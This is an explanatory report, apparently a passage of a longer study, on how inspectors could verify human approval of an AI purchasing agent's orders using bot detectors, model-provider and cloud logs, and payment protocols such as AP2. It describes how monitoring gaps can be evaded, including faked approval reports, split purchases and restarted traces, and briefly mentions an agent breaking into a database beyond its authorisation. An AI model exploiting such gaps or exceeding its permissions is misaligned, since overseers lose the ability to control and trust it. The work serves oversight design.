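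The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when the researchers tested the classifier on a task that was not in its training data. Adding browser and device details brought it back above 0.93. These scores measure how well the classifier tells one agent from another, so they don't directly measure how often it would misclassify a person as an agent.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) first tested four detectors trained to distinguish people from conventional bots. Three classified 30.0% to 39.1% of agent sessions as human, while the fourth caught every agent. With "agent" added as a third category, the detectors missed no agents, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements. But the detectors were detecting traces of Playwright, the software that controlled the browser, rather than signs of an AI model's reasoning. The study did not test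 agents that control a computer in other ways.

| Study | Human visitors | Agents | Main result | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students | Seven | F1 of 0.9994 from behaviour, but as low as 0.63 on a new task | Few people and only three tasks |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Claude, controlling a browser through Playwright | No agents missed once "agent" was a category | The signal comes from one kind of software |
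| Fayolle and colleagues | The researchers, on two of their own machines | Six | 99.3% accuracy from network and browser data, 59.6% from internet addresses alone | Hardly any variety among the human visitors |
| Xu and Li | 12 participants, four of them in the final test | Three | 95.8% average accuracy, with no person misclassified | Only 24 human visits in the final test |

Xu and Li's finding that none of the 24 human visits was wrongly flagged is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the visits were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged 11% of human visits would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes. The visits weren't independent, since each of the four people made six.

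### What an alarm is worth

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations, because most visitors are people. Suppose a web shop has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, of which 20,000 are unlabelled agents and 980,000 are people. Its detector catches 90% of the agents (18,000) and wrongly flags 1% of the people (9,800).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
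| People | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

About 35% of the flagged sessions belong to people. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are agents, s is the share of agents the detector catches and f is the false-alarm rate for people. If only 2,000 of the million sessions were agents, the same detector would flag 1,800 agents and 9,980 people, so 85% of its flags would be wrong.

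With 20,000 agents and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 5% of the flagged sessions would belong to people. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector has a false-alarm rate that low would take about 3,000 independent human sessions with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions in total. Choudhary and colleagues used a much larger set of recordings, but it shows people solving CAPTCHAs, not shopping. Real customers are also more varied than the people in these studies. For example, someone who navigates by keyboard or uses assistive software may move the mouse very little.

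The shop should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the customer for confirmation, not to cancel the order. Flags are more useful to the inspector when combined with other evidence. If the shop flags an order on the buyer's account at 14:10 on 12 March, and the duty roster shows that the buyer was on a flight at the time, the claim that the buyer placed it by hand is hard to believe. Someone may still have approved the order, and the inspector has to check that separately.

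### Refusing agents without an identifier

A service provider could go further and refuse agents that don't identify themselves. The supplier's web shop might let anyone read its catalogue but accept an agent's order only with a signed request and a delegation token. Xu and Li suggest a graded version, in which each operation requires both the usual permissions and a minimum level of confidence that the client is an agent.

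Such a rule is hard to enforce because the shop can refuse only the agents it recognises. An agent in the buyer's browser still passes as a person, while an agent that identifies itself has to meet extra conditions. If identifying their agents only brings disadvantages, operators will stop doing it. The shop could offer identified agents benefits such as faster access or higher order limits, and its contract could forbid customers from having agents order through an employee's login.

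Identifying agents can also threaten people's privacy. An identifier that names the user could let many websites link that person's activities, including visits that were previously anonymous. One remedy is a pseudonymous identifier, where the agent's host knows the user's name and reveals it only in an investigation. Naming the user matters less for the manufacturer's orders, since the supplier already knows its business customer. Behavioural detection affects the privacy of more people, because a website has to record how all its visitors type and move the mouse to find the agents among them.

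A second concern is market power. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. If many of them accepted only agents that met Cloudflare's policy, Cloudflare would have great influence over which agents could use the web. Xu and Li note that companies with a broad view of web traffic also have an advantage in building behavioural detectors. Open standards reduce dependence on these companies because any website can check a signature itself, but a small shop may still prefer to leave the checking to a large provider.

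The strongest objection to mandatory registration is that it could shut out small developers, researchers and people who run open-source agents on their own computers. It could also harm disabled people who rely on an agent to use websites that they can't easily operate themselves. Fayolle and colleagues point out that some website owners may want to admit an agent that books a train ticket but keep out other bots, which a blanket ban on automation would prevent.

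These objections are strongest for reading public pages and weakest for placing business orders, where the customer already has an account and the order creates a debt. A sensible rule would let agents read public pages without identifying themselves but require identification for orders, payments and account changes. The supplier could give the manufacturer's agent its own account, separate from the buyers' accounts, and store the agent's identifier with each order for three years. The inspector could then ask the supplier for every order from the agent's account and match each one to the firm's log and approvals. That list would still omit orders that an agent placed through a buyer's account.

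## What model and cloud providers can see

A web shop can't easily tell whether the buyer or an agent placed an order through the buyer's login. The agent's model provider is in a better position because the agent's harness sends it a request before every step. The provider therefore sees what the agent decided to do, but it learns about approvals and payments only from text that the deployer's software sends back.

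### One order from the provider's side

At 10:02 on 12 March, the harness sends the provider the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may use. The model replies with a tool call to pay €14,200 for order 5127. The provider can record the request, the reply, the time and the customer account. The manufacturer's gateway then holds the call while the finance manager decides on her phone whether to approve the payment. Neither the hold nor her decision passes through the provider's systems.

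The provider may learn the outcome from the next request, which usually includes the result of the last tool call. But a dishonest firm could program its harness to report "approved by finance" every time, and the purchase itself might be simulated. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it can't tell whether the financial trades its models order really happen. It also believes many of the apparent data thefts in its traffic are tests.

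The timing of requests is sometimes better evidence than their content. Under the manufacturer's procedure, finance approves a payment after the agent makes the tool call. If the next request arrives 0.8 seconds later and shows a completed payment, nobody could have read and approved it. A four-minute gap doesn't show that someone did, because the bank may have been slow or the firm may have added a delay.

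### Anthropic's study of API traffic

Anthropic's February 2026 study also estimates how often people are involved in what agents do. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to connect their own software to its models. Claude then classified each call from its context, including the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and the conversation history.

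| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human is involved in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A human is involved, simplest tasks only (such as editing a line of code) | 87% |
| A human is involved, highly complex tasks only (such as writing a compiler) | 67% |

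Anthropic offers two explanations for the drop from 87% to 67%. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human, but sometimes detected one where there was none. For example, if the agent is only analysing a customer's message, Claude can mistake the customer for someone directing the agent.

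The size of this error matters a great deal. Let e be the share of calls without a human that Claude wrongly labels as having one. If Claude never makes the opposite mistake, the true share of calls with a human is

h = (0.73 − e) / (1 − e)

| e | True share with a human | Share of "human" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 10% | 70% | 4% |
| 30% | 61% | 16% |
| 50% | 46% | 37% |

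Anthropic's article doesn't give a value for e. Privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the customer traffic behind the estimates, so they validated the classifier on internal data where they could. The error rate for customers' agents may differ.

The sample also counts tool calls, not agents. A coding agent that edits a file 300 times is 300 times as likely to appear as a purchasing agent that pays once, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. Rules about approval mostly concern rare, consequential actions. About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) were irreversible, and the article gives no separate figure for human involvement in them. The overall figure for human involvement could still have been 73% even if people had approved none of these calls.

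### Using provider data in an inspection

"A human is involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than the manufacturer's rule. If a buyer types "restock hydraulic parts" and the agent then pays €14,200, a human was involved even though finance never approved the payment.

A finding of "no human" doesn't prove a breach either. Anthropic warns that an agent may seem to run by itself while people review its actions at a later step that the provider can't see. For example, if the manufacturer's gateway returns only "payment sent" to the agent, the conversation won't show that the finance manager approved the payment on her phone. Claude would be right that no human appears in the context, even though the firm had kept its rule.

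Suppose the manufacturer lets its provider classify the 40 restricted payments from March, and the provider finds no human involvement in nine of them. The inspector should start by looking for a signed approval for each of those nine. If three have none, the inspector has found three breaches. The other 31 payments still need checking, because a buyer's opening request may be the only human contribution to any of them. This kind of monitoring can help an inspector choose which cases to check first, but it can't show that a firm complied.

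Published studies don't identify individual firms. Anthropic groups similar calls together and excludes groups with too few calls or customers. An inspector who wants results for one account needs the customer's consent or a legal power to demand them.

### Linking requests into sessions

Anthropic had to judge each tool call separately because it could not reliably link independent API requests into sessions (all the steps of one agent's task). One account may run hundreds of agents at once, and a harness may shorten or rewrite the conversation between requests.

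Without this link, a provider can't reliably check a cumulative limit. If the manufacturer's agent split a €14,200 purchase into three orders in separate conversations, the provider might not notice that they belonged together. The timing test has the same weakness, since it depends on matching a tool call to the request that reports its result.

In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a partial remedy. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what a program does, and a trace collects the steps of one task under a shared identifier. Traces are now available for Anthropic's API, developer toolkits and Managed Agents service. They should help an honest firm reconstruct what its agent did on 12 March. They are less useful against deception if the firm's own software assigns the identifiers, because the firm could start a new trace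 just before an unapproved payment.

Providers see much more when they run the agent themselves. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions and see when users let the agent work without approval. New users allowed this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that at least some of them were watching it.

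OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes another product of this kind. Dots are always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work in the apps a user connects. Users can set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. If the manufacturer bought such an agent and its finance team gave approvals in the same product, the provider could have records of the request, the approval and the result in one place. The inspector would have a record that the manufacturer didn't write. But OpenAI would be vouching for its own product, and would have a reason to play down a faulty approval step.

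### Monitoring for misuse

Other providers have published less about human involvement. OpenAI's figures on Codex, its coding agent, mainly cover adoption and task length. For example, the number of individual users who aren't developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025. Google doesn't appear to have published an estimate of human involvement either.

Most routine monitoring by providers looks for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A provider has no reason to know about the manufacturer's €10,000 limit unless the firm wrote it into the agent's instructions. A payment to a regular supplier looks like ordinary business to the provider, even if finance didn't approve it.

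Some newer systems look for agents that exceed their instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can flag an agent that exploits a software flaw to enter an internal database without authorisation. This would catch some serious breaches, but it falls well short of checking each approval.

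### When the provider keeps no data

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and responses after processing them. Banks and hospitals may need this to protect confidential data, but it also means the provider has no copy of the evidence.

In June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic began storing prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers its most capable models, including for customers who previously had zero retention. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and a filter that examines each request separately may miss the pattern.

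Even a provider that keeps a copy for 30 days would delete the text of 12 March on 11 April and the last of the March data on 30 April. Anthropic makes exceptions for safety investigations and for data that the law requires it to keep. An inspector with the necessary legal power should therefore ask the provider on the first day to preserve the data, before examining the firm's own log.

OpenAI instead formalised zero retention for its frontier models on 19 August and began rolling out a safety system called Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, reports that zero retention is available to eligible API customers. The safety system connects related interactions and produces a narrowly defined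 signal about the type of activity, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). OpenAI's staff don't see the underlying text, which either stays on the customer's systems or is stored by OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) promised a system that would combine zero retention with monitoring across requests. Until it was ready, eligible customers could again use two of the newest models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with zero retention. The public beta opened in November. Pogorelec describes how it works:

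1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated systems read the stored conversations and look for patterns across them. No staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them.
3. If the systems find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert and investigates.

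This works for an honest or careless firm, which may learn that its agent has misbehaved and can use the full text to find out why. A firm trying to deceive inspectors would receive the alert about its own misconduct and control the storage that holds the evidence. The inspector should ask whether the storage settings prevent deletion for a fixed period, who can change them, and whether the cloud provider logs those changes.

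Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that zero retention shifts the burden of forensic work but doesn't remove it. He also stresses that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record for businesses, and that OpenAI doesn't claim it is. A compliance officer who wants to reconstruct what the agent decided in March has to have the manufacturer keep its own copy of the text.

### What a cloud provider can see

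A cloud provider that offers a model as a service, as well as renting out computers, may see much the same as a model provider. For example, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the new safeguards itself and the data stays in its environment. If a firm instead rents bare machines and installs a model of its choice, the cloud provider usually sees only the activity around the model.

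| Evidence | What it can show | Why it seldom shows approval |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who rents the machines, and who owns that company | The person who approves payments may have no cloud account |
| Scale and timing | How many chips ran, for how long and how hard | An approved payment needs the same computing as an unapproved one |
| Network traffic | Which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent | Encryption normally hides the content |
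| Administrative logs | Who started or stopped a machine, changed a permission or created a login | They cover changes to the infrastructure, not decisions inside the firm's software |

The scale of a workload is the easiest of these to measure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's use as

computing used = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

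and report the total twice a year. Speed is in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, per second. Suppose the manufacturer rents eight chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 30% of capacity for ten hours a day. Over the 31 days of March, that comes to about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

One extra purchase would be too small to notice in this total. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) performs roughly 60 billion operations for each token, or piece of a word. If the agent processes 20,000 tokens to place an order, it uses 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about one part in two million of the month's computing.

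More refined measurements can identify the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power that one Nvidia H200 chip drew while running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their method distinguished training a model, using a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The firm can't falsify this signal as easily as the chip's own usage reports. But the method would put an agent that waits for approval in the same category as one that doesn't, because both are using a model.

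Administrative logs and network records are more promising. Suppose the cloud provider's records show that someone stopped the gateway's server at 09:50 on 12 March and restarted it at 10:15, and that the agent's server stayed on and connected directly to the bank at 10:02. The firm would need to explain that connection, since the agent should have had no route to the bank except through the gateway. The logs would also show which administrator's account stopped the server, but not whether finance had approved the payment by some other means.

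This evidence depends on the gateway running on a separate cloud server and the inspector knowing what each server does. The firm may also be able to switch off some detailed logs or choose how long to keep them. The inspector should ask for the history of those settings too, because someone may have switched off network logging to hide activity.

### US rules on identifying cloud customers

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in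 its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version appears to have followed.

The department did introduce a different rule in November 2026, which its export-control bureau presents as a way to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

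The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The manufacturer's eight chips would be about 1% of that. The rule gives data centres a reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are, but it is an export control and does not create a general requirement to identify customers.

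Even the 2024 proposal would do little to help the inspector. It would require a US provider to verify the identity of a European manufacturer that rented its machines, because the manufacturer would be a foreign customer, but it would not cover a US manufacturer. In both cases the provider would know who rented the machines, but not what the agent is allowed to do or whether anyone approved its actions.

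*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more thorough check of a customer's true owners, key personnel and stated purpose. This could help an inspector discover that two accounts belong to the same firm. The stated purpose is less useful, because a firm could honestly describe the purchasing agent as "business software" whether or not its purchases need approval.

### Several providers, resellers and self-hosted models

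A firm can reduce what any one provider sees by spreading its work across several providers, buying access through an intermediary or running the model itself. Many firms do this for ordinary reasons such as price, reliability or confidentiality, so none of these arrangements is evidence of a breach.

| Arrangement | What model and cloud providers see | Who may still hold evidence |
|---|---|---|
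| Work spread over several providers | Each sees only its own share | All of them together, if someone can combine their records |
| Purchase through a reseller | Often only the reseller's account | The reseller, which knows and bills the real customer |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Nothing | The supplier, the bank and other outsiders affected by the agent's actions |

If the agent split a purchase among three model providers, none of them could see the total, even if each could link all the requests it received. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming, when verifying a treaty, that one actor may coordinate many cloud customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that providers would probably need a platform for sharing customer information.

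Research on split workloads mostly concerns training, which uses enormous amounts of computing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that a regulator can detect training spread over several providers if each provider can recognise its own share. The paper builds a classifier for this purpose and tests it against operators who try to deceive it. Two months earlier, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had described such a test as missing. But an agent that buys spare parts doesn't train anything, and its use of a model looks like that of millions of other customers, so it certainly wouldn't stand out to a cloud provider. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that even heavy use of a model to look for software vulnerabilities would reliably stand out.

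Resellers are easier to deal with, provided they cooperate. The provider may see a single account that combines the traffic of fifty companies. It can preserve that traffic at the inspector's request, but only the reseller can identify the manufacturer's share. A contract can solve this in advance by requiring the reseller to give each customer a separate account number and include that number in every request. The 2024 US proposal addressed part of the problem by covering foreign resellers.

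Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the manufacturer could run one on its own server. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies supplying computing power could help oversee large deployments of agents that have no outside deployer, but a purchasing agent may need only one machine in the firm's basement. An inspector with access to the building could use a power measurement like Gargiulo and Kulp's to show that the machine runs a language model, which would be useful if the firm had denied having one. The inspector would still need the firm's log or records from the outsiders it dealt with to learn what the agent did.

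Self-hosting may become more common. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes similar worries about intellectual property. If a rule forced model providers to keep more data, some firms would move their agents to machines that no provider can see, which could leave inspectors with less evidence.

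### The costs of closer monitoring

A purchasing agent's prompts contain supplier prices, bank details and perhaps technical drawings. They also contain employees' messages, including things the employees never meant the provider to see. If the provider stores all this for three years so that an inspector can check forty payments a month, a single break-in could expose a lot of information unrelated to those payments.

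Technical controls reduce this risk. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read retained conversations, and only when its systems flag potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The reviewers can't copy or download the text, or alter the log of their access. Even so, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring content at the scale of a cloud provider would be legal or commercially viable. It also cites an objection that rules requiring cloud providers to identify their customers conflict with privacy law.

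The case for closer monitoring is strongest where a customer can't protect itself. Anthropic gives the example of thieves who misuse a model through a company's stolen login, which is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. The manufacturer would surely want to know if someone else were running an agent on its account. But a provider can alert it to unusual activity without keeping years of conversations.

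Closer monitoring would also increase the power of a few companies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real AI use is concentrated in a few labs. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, but the company collected the data for them and released only aggregate results. Regulators who relied on such data would have to trust the provider's sampling, classifier and decisions about data access. These companies also sell agents and can cut off a customer's access. A falsely accused manufacturer needs a way to challenge the accusation, and OpenAI's system at least lets customers submit their own data in an appeal.

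Providers could give inspectors much of what they need while storing very little data. For each tool call, the provider could keep the time, the account and a hash of the call, while the customer keeps the text. The hashes of a million tool calls would take up only 32 MB. Inspectors could use them to detect any later change to the text. If the customer deleted a call from its log, inspectors could detect that too, because the provider would have one more entry than the customer.

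The hash would need protection because payment instructions are easy to guess. Someone who knew the supplier and order number could try every amount up to €100,000 until one produced the right hash. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, giving the number to the customer and keeping no copy. The customer must then give inspectors both the text and the number on request. The rule should treat a missing number like a missing record, or a firm could hide a payment by claiming to have lost the number.

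## What payment providers can see

The model provider's copy of a tool call shows that the agent asked to pay €14,200, but not whether any money moved. The manufacturer's bank can confirm whether it did, because an agent can't complete a payment by itself. A bank or card company has to accept the instruction, check that the account holder authorised it and move the money. Financial law requires that company to keep its own record, usually for several years.

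For any account the inspector knows about, the provider's record includes payments the harness never logged, but it rarely shows who approved them or on what terms. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Several companies are now trying to attach that information to the payment.

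### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away, as Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026). *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on limiting wrong payments in batches, still cited version 0.2 in late November.

AP2 uses signed authorisations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount and the card, and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be closed, authorising one final purchase, or open, only setting conditions for a later one.

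The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. Two are the shopping agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The fifth is the trusted surface, the screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate. This surface must run ordinary software, with no language model.

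When a person is present, a purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final list of items and prices.
2. The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each containing a hash of the signed basket.
3. The trusted surface shows both to the person, who confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then signs them with the person's key.
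4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed, then sends the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, takes the payment and signs a receipt. The merchant signs a separate receipt for the order.

If the person won't be present for the purchase, they sign open mandates in advance, which contain the conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its private key and presents them together with the open ones. The rest of the process is the same.

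### A purchase of €480

At 09:00 on 12 March, the finance manager signs open mandates that let the agent buy one hydraulic pump. The agent may choose either of two models from either of two shops and spend up to €500 on the company card. At 14:20, while she is in a meeting, the agent finds one of the models for €480.

| Party | What it checks | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The agent's key is the one named in the open checkout mandate, the shop is on the list, the basket holds one permitted pump, and the hash matches the basket | The €500 ceiling, which is in the payment mandate |
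| Credential provider | The agent's key is the one named in the open payment mandate, €480 is within €500, the shop and card are on the lists, and the mandate has not expired | Which pump the agent is buying |
| Card network, if it takes part | The same payment conditions | Which pump the agent is buying |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token belongs to this basket | The firm's internal rules |

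All the checks succeed, and the order goes through. It also complies with the manufacturer's policy if it stays within the cumulative limit, because the policy allows standing approval for small orders from listed suppliers.

The inspector can tell from the signatures which mode the agent used. Here the agent signed the closed mandates with its own key, and they came with open mandates naming that key. So the finance manager approved the conditions, not this particular pump at this price. If she had signed the closed mandates with her own key, she would have been approving the exact purchase.

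But AP2 also lets the company that supplies the agent sign for the user after she confirms on that company's screen. This signature shows only that the supplier vouches for her approval. If the manufacturer built its own agent, it might hold the signing key itself. If the merchant and payment companies had also accepted it as a trusted supplier, it could then sign "human present" mandates that no human had seen. A signature made with a key that the bank issued to the finance manager's phone would be much better evidence of her approval.

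An agent's signature doesn't prove a breach either, because the finance manager may have approved the same purchase in the firm's own gateway at 14:19. If she did, her signed approval should be in the log.

The inspector can ask the credential provider, network or processor for the payment mandate and the merchant for the checkout mandate, then match the two by their shared hash. AP2 doesn't cover retention or retrieval, so it doesn't require anyone to keep the mandates for the inspector. The manufacturer's contracts should require the outside companies to keep both mandates and both receipts for three years, the same period as the approval records.

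### Who stops a second purchase?

Suppose the agent orders a €480 pump from each of the two shops in the same minute, using the same open mandates. Each order is under €500, but together they cost €960.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* forbids the shopping agent from using the open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first purchase. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping purchases, but don't have to. The manufacturer runs the shopping agent and is therefore responsible for policing itself. The documentation suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This is a sensible defence against a language model's mistakes, but a deceptive firm can rewrite the code.

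An explicit budget is a stronger limit. For mandates that the agent may use repeatedly, AP2 lets the user set a maximum total, and whoever checks the mandate must add each approved amount to a running sum. With a budget of €500, the purchase of the second €480 pump would fail. But if the open mandate permits cards from two credential providers, both purchases might go through, because each provider might count only the €480 charged to its own card.

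A budget also applies to only one open mandate, so ten mandates with budgets of €500 each allow the agent to spend €5,000. AP2 has no standard condition for a rolling 30-day total across mandates, so the manufacturer still has to calculate its cumulative limit in one place. Firms could also make honest mistakes with units. The documentation defines an amount range in cents but shows a budget of "1000.00", so a firm that enters 50000 for a €500 budget might authorise €50,000.

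*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a way to handle simultaneous requests. In its example, a company's agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000 and requests a payment of $3,800. The system reserves the $3,800 before issuing a single-use credential. A second request can't use the same money, even if it arrives in the same second.

The inspector can find double use after the fact without the agent's help. Each closed mandate contains a hash of its open mandate, so the inspector can group the purchases by that hash and add up the amounts. This works only if the payment companies hand over all the mandates, including those the firm would prefer to omit.

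### Verifiable Intent, Visa and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), developed with Google, uses a similar chain of signatures. A credential provider signs a credential that links the cardholder to a key on their device. The cardholder then uses that key to sign either a final purchase or a set of conditions. If they sign conditions, the agent adds a third layer, with one part for the payment network and another for the merchant. A purchase that the cardholder confirmed personally has only two layers, so the inspector can count the layers to tell which kind it was.

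The draft also suggests that a cardholder's signed approval of a final purchase should last about 15 minutes, and that conditions the cardholder signs in advance should last from 24 hours to 30 days. Software can enforce limits on the amount and the merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only for information.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to help merchants distinguish agents that Visa recognises from unknown bots. A supplier would learn that a recognised agent had come to buy something, but the agent's signature alone wouldn't show that the buyer's finance manager had approved the order.

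| Scheme | What it shows an outsider | Evidence of a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | What the user authorised, what the agent bought and whether the payment succeeded | A signature on the final purchase or on conditions for it |
| Verifiable Intent | A chain of authority from the card provider to the user and, if needed, to the agent | A signature on the final purchase or on conditions for it |
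| Trusted Agent Protocol | A recognised agent is visiting the merchant | None in the agent's signature |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for the passkeys that replace passwords, is trying to turn some of this work into common standards. It announced the project on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how to distinguish actions started by a user from those started by an agent. That distinction would help inspectors well beyond payments.

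Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. AP2's mandates are also signed evidence, so the two overlap more than his description suggests.

### How much of this is in use

There is little public evidence of adoption. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 for their August 2026 study, so they had to build their own test system. AP2's sample programs also simulate the payment companies. Mastercard was further along commercially, since Fourez (2026) promised in March, in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, that the company would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service within months. But a planned integration doesn't show how many payments carry the evidence, and the specification was still a version 0.1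 draft in April.

Companies are releasing products without waiting for a common standard. In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

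EMVCo, the body that manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for comment. It proposes a service through which payment companies could register and retrieve what a consumer authorised, along with a marker for transactions that involve an agent. If card companies adopted both, the inspector could ask for records of all the manufacturer's agent payments and the authorisation behind each one. For now, the inspector should expect an ordinary card or bank statement, and only rarely a chain of mandates.

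### What a valid mandate leaves open

If finance had written its January authorisation as an open mandate for orders of up to €20,000 each until June, a €14,200 order in March would have passed every check by the merchant and the payment companies. It would still have broken the manufacturer's rule, which requires per-action approval for an order of that size. A payment protocol can't determine which form of approval a limit requires.

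The firm can make the two agree by never signing an open mandate above its own limit. A larger order would then need a closed mandate signed by the finance manager. In *Provable Authority*, a manager's approval of a payment beyond the agent's authority likewise covers only that transaction and doesn't raise the agent's limit. If a merchant or credential provider can't verify the conditions, AP2 lets it ask for the person's direct approval.

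An inspector can't tell from a mandate alone whether the right person signed it. In AP2, the "user" is whoever has financial authority for the purchase, and none of AP2's standard conditions requires this person to be on the finance team or to be someone other than the requester. The inspector needs the firm's dated list of approvers to check both points.

A signature also doesn't show that the person read the terms. According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent requires a biometric step before an agent can buy. That step is good evidence that the cardholder was present, but people often approve requests without paying attention, and giving a fingerprint takes no longer than clicking a button. AP2's mandates can include the time of signing but have no standard field for when the request appeared on the screen, so the inspector can't calculate how long the person had to read it.

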